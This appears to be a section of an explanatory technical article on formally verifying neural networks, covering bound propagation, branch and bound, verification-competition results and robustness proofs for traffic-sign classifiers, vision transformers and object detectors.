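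### From two ReLUs to a deep network

For a classifier, the quantity to bound is the margin between the correct label's score and a rival's. The margin is a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear expression in the values of the layer before. The verifier repeats the step there and works backwards until only the pixels remain:

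margin ≥ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

If every pixel xᵢ may differ from its original value x₀ᵢ by at most ε, the worst case moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum. The lowest value of the right-hand side is then

w₁x₀₁ + … + wₙx₀ₙ + c − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

In the small example, x₀ = 0, ε = 0.5, w = 0.5 and c = 0.75, so the formula gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, as before. This method, called linear bound propagation, mostly involves multiplying large arrays of numbers, which graphics processors do quickly.

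Before it can draw the lines, the verifier needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input z of every ReLU, which it can compute with the same backward procedure, one layer after another. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable. It either passes its input through or returns zero for the whole perturbation set, and the verifier can represent it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and its upper line is

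ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Only unstable ReLUs make the bounds looser. In the example, ReLU(x + 1) is stable and ReLU(x) is unstable. A larger ε widens the range at each ReLU and makes more of them unstable, and the looseness from one layer widens the ranges in the next. The verdict can therefore depend on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark generator, Relusplitter, that makes a property harder to prove by turning stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes.

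### Splitting the problem into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. In the example, it can split the range at x = 0 and return to plain intervals. For x from −0.5 to 0, ReLU(x) is zero, so y lies between 0.5 and 1. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first term lies between 1 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The lower limit is 0.5 in both halves, so even plain intervals, the crudest method, now prove the property.

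In branch and bound, the verifier keeps a list of open cases. It closes a case when the bounds prove the property there, and otherwise splits it further. It stops when no cases are left or when it finds an input that violates the property.

Splitting the input ranges works well if there are only a few inputs. For images, verifiers usually split on an unstable ReLU instead, assuming that its input is negative in one case and positive in the other, which makes that ReLU linear in each case. After the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, each case is a problem in linear inequalities that an exact solver can settle, so branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks. With k unstable ReLUs there may be 2ᵏ cases, so the method's practical value depends on bounds tight enough to close most branches early.

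The verifier should also use the assumption that defines each case. Take the case x ≤ 0, in which y = x + 1. If the verifier lets x run over its full range up to 0.5 anyway, the upper limit comes out as 1.5. It can do better by adding −βx, with β any number that is at least zero. This term is never negative when x ≤ 0, so

y ≤ x + 1 − βx = (1 − β)x + 1

With β = 1 the upper limit is 1, even over the full range of x. The verifier can tune β the same way it tunes the slopes. The tool α,β-CROWN, built mainly at the University of Illinois, is named after these two sets of adjustable numbers, α for the slopes and β for the case assumptions.

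Results from the 2026 verification competition give a rough idea of how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses optimised linear bounds but never splits. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting explains only part of the difference, because α,β-CROWN also tightens bounds in other ways. On a set of 60 image-robustness problems that included many hard ones, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 27.

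### Solvers, star sets and zonotopes

Other verifiers hand the network to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, a ReLU has an exact description. Write h for ReLU(x) and let b be a switch that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ 0.5b, h ≤ x + 0.5(1 − b)

If b = 1, these inequalities force h = x, and if b = 0, they force h = 0. A solver that minimises x + 1 − h under these conditions finds the true minimum, 0.5. Such solvers usually begin by letting b take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives 2h ≤ x + 0.5, which is the upper line 0.5x + 0.25 again. The solver therefore starts from much the same relaxation as bound propagation and then branches on b. But it does more work per case, and α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

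*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes Marabou, a toolkit from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford, which checks a property by searching for a counterexample. In the example it would look for an x that makes y less than 0.25. If ReLU(x) is active, y is 1, and if it is inactive, y is at least 0.5. Both cases contradict y < 0.25, so no counterexample exists and the property holds. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. If a contradiction arises after ten assumptions, but two of them, "ReLU 3 is active" and "ReLU 8 is inactive", are enough to cause it, the tool records that pair and skips every later case that contains it.

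The star-set method works forwards through the network. A star set consists of a centre point, a list of directions, and linear inequalities that limit how far one may move along each direction. In the example, the two ReLUs receive the pair (x + 1, x), which traces a straight segment from (0.5, −0.5) to (1.5, 0.5) as x varies. The exact method cuts this segment where x = 0 and applies the ReLU to each piece. The first piece then runs from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0), and the second from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0.5 to 1 for the first piece and exactly 1 for the second, so the method finds the true range, 0.5 to 1.

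Each unstable ReLU can double the number of stars, so an approximate version keeps a single star and bounds the ReLU's output h by h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h ≤ 0.5x + 0.25. The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets, and NNV also applies them to segmentation networks. When a property fails, the exact method can return every input that violates it, which gives an engineer more information than a single violating image.

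The tools CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, a related representation that takes less computation. Zonotopes drop the extra inequalities, so each direction's coefficient only has to lie between −1 and 1. A zonotope has to enclose ReLU(x) between two parallel lines, here 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.25, which gives y an upper limit of 1.25.

| Method | Limits on y | Proves y ≥ 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 1.5 | No |
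| Linear bounds, slope a = 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Linear bounds, slope a = 1 | 0.5 to 1 | Yes |
| Zonotope | 0.5 to 1.25 | Yes |
| Intervals after a split at x = 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming or exact star sets | 0.5 to 1 | Yes |

These families now overlap. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some problems, NeuralSAT checks its cases with computed bounds, and PyRAT combines zonotopes with branch and bound.

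### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Exact verification of a ReLU network means deciding whether any input violates the property, and this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time. Given which ReLUs are active at the violating input, the check only requires solving a system of linear inequalities.

The question is at least as hard as any other in NP because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. One of the competition's benchmarks does this with 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the value ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. One such ReLU per clause lets the network count the failures, and it outputs

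y₁ = 1 − (number of failed clauses)

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the puzzle. The network therefore computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A second output, y₂, is the sum of these values. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The construction needs one ReLU per clause and two per variable, the same number as in the benchmark's networks.

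A verifier that could decide every property of ReLU networks in polynomial time could therefore also be used to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. That would prove that P = NP, which nobody has proved or disproved, so there is good reason not to expect a complete verifier that is fast on every network.

NP-completeness doesn't establish that the worst case takes exponential time, and it doesn't describe typical cases. It concerns the family of all ReLU networks, including those built to encode a puzzle. A trained sign classifier may be much easier to verify, or it may be too large. Verifiers can often handle even the puzzle networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 three tools solved all 100 in the benchmark, which have 2 to 100 variables. PyRAT found a solution for all 50 solvable puzzles but confirmed only 9 of the 50 unsolvable ones. NP-completeness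 also doesn't restrict incomplete verifiers.

### How the competition compares the tools

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in one benchmark should total at most six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost and scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A tool can therefore score 100 without proving anything, as long as no other tool does better.

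The competition has had two tracks since 2024. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and any other benchmark that received a vote goes into the extended track. The table gives the regular-track scores of the tools that took part in both 2025 and 2026, and of Vibecheck, which first entered in 2026. In 2025 the organisers reran the counterexamples and scored the results under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly, while the tolerant rule allowed it to miss by up to one millionth.

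| Tool | Main method | 2025, strict | 2025, tolerant | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 2344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture of methods with branch and bound | – | – | 2278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 1813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning with computed bounds | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 1725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1149.5 |
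| CORA | Zonotopes | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1055.5 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 740.8 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation, unsound | 593.3 | 529.0 | 450.8 |
| Highest possible score | | 1600 | 1600 | 2400 |

α,β-CROWN won in both years, as it had in 2024. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. Vibecheck came close behind, although its two developers had produced it in two months by having an AI system, Claude Code, write the program. The reports for both years conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

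These scores are weaker evidence of soundness than they look, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and catch a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On one image benchmark with 200 problems in 2025, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples under the strict scoring. Those add up to 219, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 problems, and one of them was wrong each time. Under the tolerant scoring, the organisers penalised NNV for exactly 19 answers. Kaulen and colleagues say a second scoring is needed because rounding errors can make the same counterexample succeed on one machine and fail on another. NNV also has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may account for some of the errors.

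SoundnessBench is a more direct test, with counterexamples deliberately hidden where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. All 50 of its properties in 2025 were false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every one, but NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 as proved and CORA 18. A carmaker relying on either of those two tools alone would have had no warning of the errors. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

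### Binarized traffic-sign classifiers

A traffic-sign classifier is the simplest vehicle module these tools have been applied to in the competition. Its specification is just the local robustness formula, with no bounding boxes or matching. But a proof assumes that an earlier module has found the sign and cropped the image correctly.

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara supplied the competition's traffic-sign benchmark. Its three networks are binarized, meaning that weights, and often the values passed between layers, can only be +1 or −1. Such networks need less memory and energy, which matters in a car. The three networks were trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs in 43 classes.

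| Image size (pixels) | Parameters | Accuracy, German signs | Accuracy, Belgian signs | Accuracy, Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 81.54% | – | – |

For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan drew three test images at random and stated the robustness property at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The resulting 45 problems each have a limit of 480 seconds, which adds up to exactly the six hours allowed.

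No tool proved any of the 45 properties in 2025. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 and left 2 undecided. It still received the full 100 points for the benchmark, and no other tool scored any.

The 43 counterexamples leave only two of the 45 problems open. Nine of the 45 use the smallest radius, which lets each colour value change by at most 1. At least seven of those nine have a counterexample, so changes this small were enough to produce a wrong label. Some of the original images may already have been misclassified, but the networks' error rates suggest this would be true of only about one image in nine. A network can therefore label over 96% of German test signs correctly and still not be robust to changes that no driver would see.

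Binarization probably contributes to this. A binarized unit returns the sign of its input. If the input can vary from −0.01 to 0.01, a ReLU returns at most 0.01, but a binarized unit can jump between −1 and +1. A tiny change in a few pixels can therefore flip units in the first layers, and the flips then spread to later layers. The jump also makes verification harder, because when a unit's input can be positive or negative, the verifier can only bound its output by −1 and +1, its full range.

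The difficulty of proving these networks robust may not extend to sign classifiers in general. The benchmark has only nine images and three networks of an unusual type, and nothing in it indicates that the networks were trained for robustness. Classifiers of similar size are easier to prove robust after such training. On two networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 127 of 200 problems in 2026 and found counterexamples for another 33. The designers had already removed the images that simple linear bounds could settle, so the share over all images would be higher. A sign classifier trained in the same way could probably be proved robust to changes of one or two brightness levels, though none of the competition's benchmarks has tested this.

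Robust training reduces accuracy, however. Training for changes of up to 2 levels produced the CIFAR-10 classifier with 83.54% accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, labels only 57.19% of test images correctly, and the verifier can prove robustness for 35.49%. Proofs at a radius of 10 or 15, the largest in the traffic-sign benchmark, would probably require giving up a lot of accuracy.

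Verifying such networks is also slow in the hardest cases. The organisers' data cover 60,000 robustness problems on six specially trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 problems, or 5%. On one of the wider networks it ran out of time on 14%, and that network had a lower certified accuracy than its narrower counterpart despite labelling more images correctly.

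### Two inputs instead of thousands

The other traffic-sign benchmark, CCTSDB, is named after a collection of Chinese traffic-sign photographs. Its networks have about 100,000 parameters. Its 39 problems have only two effective input dimensions, which means that two numbers determine everything in the image that isn't fixed in advance. The published competition reports don't explain what these numbers control.

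In 2025 both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT settled all 39 problems, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Having few inputs helps a lot. With two inputs, a verifier can cut each range into 100 pieces and check 10,000 small squares, with tight bounds on each. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 input values, and cutting each range once would give 2¹²²⁸⁸ boxes. The cGAN benchmark also benefits from having only five inputs. Three tools solved all 21 of its problems in 2025, even though its networks are large.

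Specifications that vary a few meaningful parameters, such as brightness or fog strength, are preferable to those that let every pixel vary independently, because they are closer to what happens on the road and existing tools can often determine whether a network satisfies them.

In 2025 the traffic-sign, CCTSDB, vision-transformer and simplified YOLO object-detector benchmarks were in the competition's extended track. Fewer than half of the teams had voted for each. The regular track included the cGAN benchmark and the indoor camera-motion benchmark MetaRoom, where the leading tools settled 99 or 100 of 100 problems at very small radii. For 2026 the teams voted the traffic-sign, vision-transformer and YOLO benchmarks into the regular track, while CCTSDB stayed in the extended track. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 points in the 2026 extended track, so no tool did better than it on CCTSDB.

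### Vision transformers

Many newer perception networks are transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to let each patch use information from all the others. Attention multiplies values that both depend on the image, then applies the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Unlike a ReLU, neither operation is made up of straight pieces.

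Multiplication shows the difficulty. Suppose p and q both lie between −1 and 1. The tightest linear bounds on their product over that square are

pq ≥ −p − q − 1, pq ≥ p + q − 1, pq ≤ p − q + 1, pq ≤ q − p + 1

At p = q = 0 the product is 0, but these bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of p at zero halves the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds, from 2 to 1. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the ReLU exactly linear on each side, but a product stays curved over any range, however small, so the verifier may have to keep splitting.

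The α,β-CROWN team designed the competition's vision-transformer benchmark, which uses two networks with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Practical vision transformers commonly have tens of millions. The benchmark networks have two or three layers and three parallel attention heads. The team also replaced layer normalisation, the usual method of rescaling values inside a transformer, with a simpler method that becomes a fixed linear step after training. The two networks correctly label 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 test images.

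Each network is tested on 100 images, with a permitted change of one brightness level and a limit of 100 seconds. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. These results understate how well the tools do on an average image, because the designers removed images that basic linear bounds could settle quickly. They also removed images for which an attack succeeded, which leaves few counterexamples that could expose a false proof. Brix and colleagues report that the 2024 competition version of Marabou was unsound on this benchmark, because the commercial optimiser it relied on could return "no violation" where one was expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the error.

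Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition also includes VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, about 1,800 times as many as the larger of the two transformers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 problems, 17 of them with a proof. It was also the most successful tool on the transformer benchmark, but it left 75 of those 200 problems undecided. The transformer problems allow all 3,072 input values to change at once, while some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. VGG-16 also contains no attention.

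## Proving that an object detector keeps its box

A classifier returns one label per image, but an object detector returns a list of boxes whose length can vary between images. The network first proposes far more boxes than there are objects. The verification competition includes a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used family of camera detectors. This version divides a small image into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. Each box has a position, a size, a confidence score and a score for every class.

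A verifier has to follow these proposals through several steps that a classifier doesn't have. Many detectors start from template boxes of fixed size and position, called anchors, and output offsets that shift and stretch each one. Converting these offsets to coordinates involves exponentials or similar curves, which straight-line bounds fit poorly. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) comes next, and a tiny change in the image can make it keep a different box. The requirement is also awkward to express, because intersection over union (IoU) multiplies and divides coordinates, while most verifiers expect one that adds up outputs with fixed weights.

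### Missed, mislabelled and invented objects

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, turned a detector's possible mistakes into properties that a verifier can check. Let G₁, …, Gₘ be the true boxes in an image, D₁, …, Dₙ the detected boxes, and τ a threshold, usually 0.5. The properties must hold for every image in the perturbation set:

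No misdetection: for every Gᵢ there is a Dⱼ with IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) > τ

No misclassification: for every Gᵢ there is a Dⱼ with IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) > τ and the same class

No overdetection: for every Dⱼ there is a Gᵢ with IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ) > τ and the same class

The first two also require at least as many detections as objects, and the third requires no more detections than objects. A car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, and a car that detects a pedestrian who isn't there may brake for no reason.

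A carmaker would want to rule out both mistakes, because in a crowd the first property can hold even when a box is misplaced. Suppose the boxes of two pedestrians overlap with an IoU of 0.6. A single detection around the first pedestrian then counts as a detection of both. If the detector places its second box on empty pavement, the list still has the right length and the first property holds, but the third property fails.

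In the experiments, each image contains one object and the network returns one box. Misdetection and overdetection are then the same mistake, because a box that misses the object is also a box around nothing.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, use a similar property for images with one object, which they call box stability. If b(x) is the highest-scoring box for image x, and G is the true box, then

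IoU(b(x), G) ≥ t for every x in C

The property compares the detector's box with the true one, so a detector that puts its box in the same wrong place every time fails. The true box has to be the same for every image in C, which is reasonable for noise and lighting but not for camera movement, which would shift the object within the image.

### Bounding the overlap

Cohen and colleagues work at Airbus and at ONERA, the French aerospace research laboratory. Their application is a landing aid in which one network draws a box around the runway in a camera image and a second locates the runway's corners inside that box. They verify the first network in two steps.

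In the first step, an existing verifier computes bounds on the network's outputs over the perturbation set, which give a range for each of the four box coordinates. The second step uses those ranges to find the lowest possible IoU with the true box, and the box is stable if that IoU is at least 0.5.

Suppose the true box is [0, 0, 10, 10], which lists the left, lower, right and upper edges, and each predicted edge may be off by up to 1. The left and lower edges then lie between −1 and 1, and the right and upper edges between 9 and 11. The simplest way to bound the IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to each operation in its formula:

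smallest intersection: (9 − 1) × (9 − 1) = 64

largest predicted area: (11 + 1) × (11 + 1) = 144

largest union: 100 + 144 − 64 = 180

lowest IoU: 64 / 180 = 0.36

This lower bound is sound, but it is too low to prove that the IoU meets a threshold of 0.5. It is too low because it takes the intersection from the smallest possible box and the area from the largest, and no single box is both. The same method gives an upper bound of 100/64, or 1.56, although no IoU can exceed 1.

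Cohen and colleagues found an exact method. They showed that when one edge moves and the others stay put, the IoU rises as the edge approaches its true position and falls as it moves away. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, and with four edges there are only 16 boxes to check. Here the worst is [1, 1, 9, 9], which lies inside the true box and has an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64. The largest box, [−1, −1, 11, 11], has an IoU of 100/144 = 0.69. The exact method therefore proves, from the same ranges, that the IoU meets the threshold of 0.5. If the ranges for the left and right edges overlap, the box may have no width, and the lowest IoU is 0.

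The result is exact for the four ranges, but it may not be exact for the network. If a change in the image always moves the whole box without resizing it, the worst case in the example is a diagonal shift by 1, with an IoU of 81/119, or 0.68. The method still reports 0.64 because the ranges don't include the fact that the edges move together.

The two test networks were small. One had two convolutional layers and located a handwritten digit on a black background of 90 by 90 pixels. The other had three and located a runway in an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Both output only the four coordinates of one box, without anchors or scores, so neither had to choose the highest-scoring box. Cohen and colleagues used 40 images per dataset. The runway images were synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from about 0.6 to 2 kilometres away.

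The table shows the share of runway boxes that each method proved stable at a threshold of 0.5. The sizes of the changes are given in brightness levels, assuming pixel values were scaled to between 0 and 1, as is usual.

| Type of change | Largest change (levels) | Interval arithmetic | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in each pixel | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Independent noise in each pixel | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
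| Independent noise in each pixel | 0.20 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 1.0 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 1.5 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Same brightness shift everywhere | 2.0 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

These percentages fit 36 images rather than 40, so Cohen and colleagues may have left out images the network already failed on.

The exact method clearly helps and adds almost nothing to the running time, most of which goes into the first step. The choice of method for the first step matters just as much. The figures above use linear bounds that the verifier carries back to the pixels. When Cohen and colleagues used plain intervals inside the network instead, they couldn't prove any box stable, however they bounded the IoU.

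The noise results cover very little in practice. A camera usually stores whole brightness levels, so the only image it can store within 0.2 levels of the original is the original. Resizing eases this limit slightly, since averaging several pixels produces fractional values. The brightness results are more useful, but they cover a shift of only two levels, which is far too small for anyone to notice.

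Cohen and colleagues also followed the aircraft along an approach and found that the guaranteed IoU was lowest far from the runway. For one distant image, a brightness shift of half a level lowered it to 0.34. They interpret this as a flaw in the network. That may be right, because an error of one pixel matters more for a small box, but a low guaranteed value doesn't prove that any image produces such a poor box, and the method can't find counterexamples. They don't say at what distance a detector should have to be stable or what threshold it should meet, which a carmaker would also have to decide for distant pedestrians.

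They also suggest combining the proof with an existing one for the second network. If the first network tolerates noise of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the second only 10⁻⁸, the pair should tolerate 10⁻⁸. This isn't sound as it stands, because the second network receives the part of the image inside the first network's box, and even a stable box may move slightly. A proof about noise in one fixed crop doesn't cover the different crops that result.

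### Adding the overlap to the network

Elboher and colleagues kept the verifier as it was and changed the network. Most verifiers can't handle division by a quantity that depends on the image, so they rewrote the condition without it. With I for the area of the intersection and U for the area of the union,

IoU > τ is equivalent to z = I − τU > 0

They added layers after the network's output that compute I, U and finally z. The verifier then only has to prove that one output is positive, which is a standard problem.

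Rewriting the condition doesn't by itself tighten the bounds. In the example with the 10 by 10 box and τ = 0.5, the true minimum of z is 64 − 50 = 14, so the property holds, but interval arithmetic combines the smallest intersection with the largest union and gets 64 − 90 = −26. Rewriting helps because α,β-CROWN, the tool that Elboher and colleagues used, can then apply its linear bounds and branch and bound to the added layers too, and can search for an image that makes z negative. Bounding z is still difficult because an area is the product of a width and a height that both depend on the image. Splitting such a product into cases never makes it exactly linear, which is also true of the products in a transformer's attention.

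The verifier also has to prove that the class stays correct. Elboher and colleagues treat the box and the class as two separate problems. They first try to break each property with an attack, then try to prove each with quick, incomplete bounds. If the result is still undecided, they run the complete verifier on both problems with a time limit, which they double until they have an answer. A proof requires both properties to hold, so one violation is enough to reject the detector.

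They trained three networks similar to those of Cohen and colleagues, for digits, runways and German traffic signs. Where a dataset had more than one class, the network had a separate output for the class. They tested 100 images per dataset at 17 noise levels. The runway network had about 17 million parameters, but even without noise its average IoU was 0.52, barely above the threshold, so some of its violations probably have little to do with robustness.

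The comparison with the earlier method covers 680 digit problems and 720 runway problems.

| Dataset | Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Exact IoU bounds of Cohen and colleagues | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| Digits | Added layers with α,β-CROWN | 183 | 240 | 257 |
| Runways | Exact IoU bounds of Cohen and colleagues | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| Runways | Added layers with α,β-CROWN | 175 | 259 | 286 |

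The published table lists 135 runway proofs for the new method, but 175 is the number that fits both the 720 problems and the total of 434 solved problems given in the text.

Elboher and colleagues stress that their method solved about 70% more problems than the runner-up, but all of that gain comes from counterexamples. The runner-up, an older method, proved more boxes stable on both datasets and took about a hundredth of a second per problem, compared with one to three seconds for theirs. The comparison also left out the older method's strongest version, which produced the percentages in the table of runway results above, because it didn't work at the noise levels they tested. An engineer who wants proofs should therefore keep the older method's specialised IoU bounds and use α,β-CROWN to look for violations in the remaining cases.

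The traffic-sign network is the only one here that deals with roads. It takes 64-by-64-pixel images, labels 83.2% of signs correctly and has an average IoU of 0.73. At a noise level of 10⁻⁴, the verifier proved that all 100 boxes kept an IoU above 0.5. When Elboher and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.6 and 0.7, the number of proofs fell to 84 and 55. Noise of 10⁻⁴ is about a fortieth of a brightness level, so most of the boxes that could not be proved at the higher thresholds probably missed them even in the original image. At 10⁻², or about 2.5 brightness levels, the verifier found 4, 28 and 58 counterexamples at the three thresholds.

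Each photograph in this dataset is already cropped to one sign, so the network has to place a box around a sign that fills much of the image. This is much easier than finding a sign in a photograph of a whole street.

### From anchor offsets to corners

These networks output coordinates directly, but common detectors such as SSD and the early versions of YOLO use anchors. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to these anchor-based detectors. The group works at Safe Intelligence, a verification company, and Imperial College London.

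In YOLOv2, for example, the network outputs an offset o₀ for the horizontal position and o₂ for the width:

centre = (σ(o₀) + p₀) · s

width = p₂ · exp(o₂) · s

Here p₀ is the position of the grid cell, p₂ is the width of the anchor, and s is the size of a cell in pixels. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Similar formulas give the vertical position and the height. The left and right edges of the box are each half the width from its centre.

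The method of Cohen and colleagues can be applied after converting the ranges for the offsets into ranges for the edges, but the conversion loses information. Suppose the true box again runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, the predicted centre lies between 4.5 and 5.5, and the width between 8 and 12, with the same limits vertically. The left edge then lies between −1.5 and 1.5 and the right edge between 8.5 and 11.5. If each edge can take any value in its range, the box could run from 1.5 to 8.5 in both directions. The network can't produce a box only 7 wide, but the proof has to allow for it, and its IoU is 49/100 = 0.49, so the proof fails at a threshold of 0.5.

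Brückner and colleagues keep the limits on the centre and the width, and express them as conditions on the edges. With z₀ for the left edge and z₂ for the right,

2 × lowest centre ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 2 × highest centre

lowest width ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ highest width

In the example, z₀ + z₂ must lie between 9 and 11, and z₂ − z₀ between 8 and 12. The box from 1.5 to 8.5 violates the second condition. The worst remaining box is 8 by 8 and lies inside the true box. Its IoU is 0.64, so the proof succeeds.

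This works because each formula's value always increases with its offset. The limits on an offset therefore give exact limits on the centre or the width, and the verifier doesn't have to approximate the exponential or σ with straight lines.

The worst box no longer has to be one of 16, because the allowed pairs (z₀, z₂) now form a tilted rectangle. Brückner and colleagues showed that it is still enough to check a short list of points. Inside the rectangle, moving an edge towards or away from its true position always changes the IoU, so the highest and lowest values can't occur there unless an edge coincides with a true edge. Along each piece of the border, the IoU either stays constant or changes in one direction only, so only the ends of the piece matter. That leaves 13 points:

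- the 4 corners of the rectangle
- the 8 points where the lines along its four sides cross the lines z₀ = true left edge and z₂ = true right edge
- the point where both edges are correct

The vertical edges give another 13 points, and combining the two lists gives 13 × 13 = 169 boxes. The program discards those that violate the conditions and computes the IoU of the rest. The work per box does not depend on the size of the network.

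A detector with anchors also proposes many boxes, and the verifier may not be able to determine which has the highest score. Suppose the first box scores between 0.5 and 0.9, the second between 0.7 and 0.8, and a third between 0.1 and 0.6. The second always scores at least 0.7, so the third can't have the highest score, but either of the other two can. IoUCert keeps every box whose highest possible score is at least the largest guaranteed score, which is 0.7 here. It reports the detector as robust only if all of these candidates overlap the true box sufficiently and have the right class, and the highest score is certain to exceed the detector's threshold. If every candidate fails, it reports a violation. Otherwise, it splits the problem and tries again using Venus, a complete verifier developed at Imperial College.

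Verifying YOLOv3 also required a change in how the verifier bounds the network's leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small factor α instead of replacing them with zero. For an input between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the verifier needs a straight line that stays below the function. Earlier work always gave this line the slope α. Brückner and colleagues showed that the gap between the line and the function is smallest with slope α if u is less than |l|, and with slope 1 otherwise.

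### Proofs for SSD and YOLO variants

Brückner and colleagues tested four networks, each on 50 images that it had handled correctly before any change. Three find runways. They are an SSD with 11.3 million parameters and two copies of YOLOv3-tiny, a compact version of YOLOv3, with 8.7 million each. The fourth is the reduced YOLOv2 from the verification competition, which detects objects in everyday photographs. The table gives the number of images, out of 50, for which IoUCert proved the detection robust to a brightness shift, with the average time per image in brackets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels.

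| Network | Image size | Shift up to 0.1 | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 128 × 128 | 40 (731 s) | 9 (458 s) | 0 (222 s) |
| YOLOv2, reduced | 52 × 52 | 47 (24 s) | 28 (39 s) | 4 (10 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 64 × 64 | 50 (20 s) | 50 (56 s) | 47 (90 s) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 | 50 (191 s) | 42 (381 s) | 40 (593 s) |

For nearly all the other images, the tool showed that the property fails. It ran out of time on only three SSD images, all at the largest shift.

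The networks were more robust to changes in contrast. At a strength of 0.3, IoUCert proved robustness for 30 images with the SSD, 48 with YOLOv2, and 50 and 43 with the YOLOv3 networks for smaller and larger images. Horizontal motion blur over five pixels hardly affected the YOLOv3 networks, with 45 and 49 images still provably robust at full strength. The YOLOv3 network for larger images was more accurate but also more sensitive to brightness and contrast.

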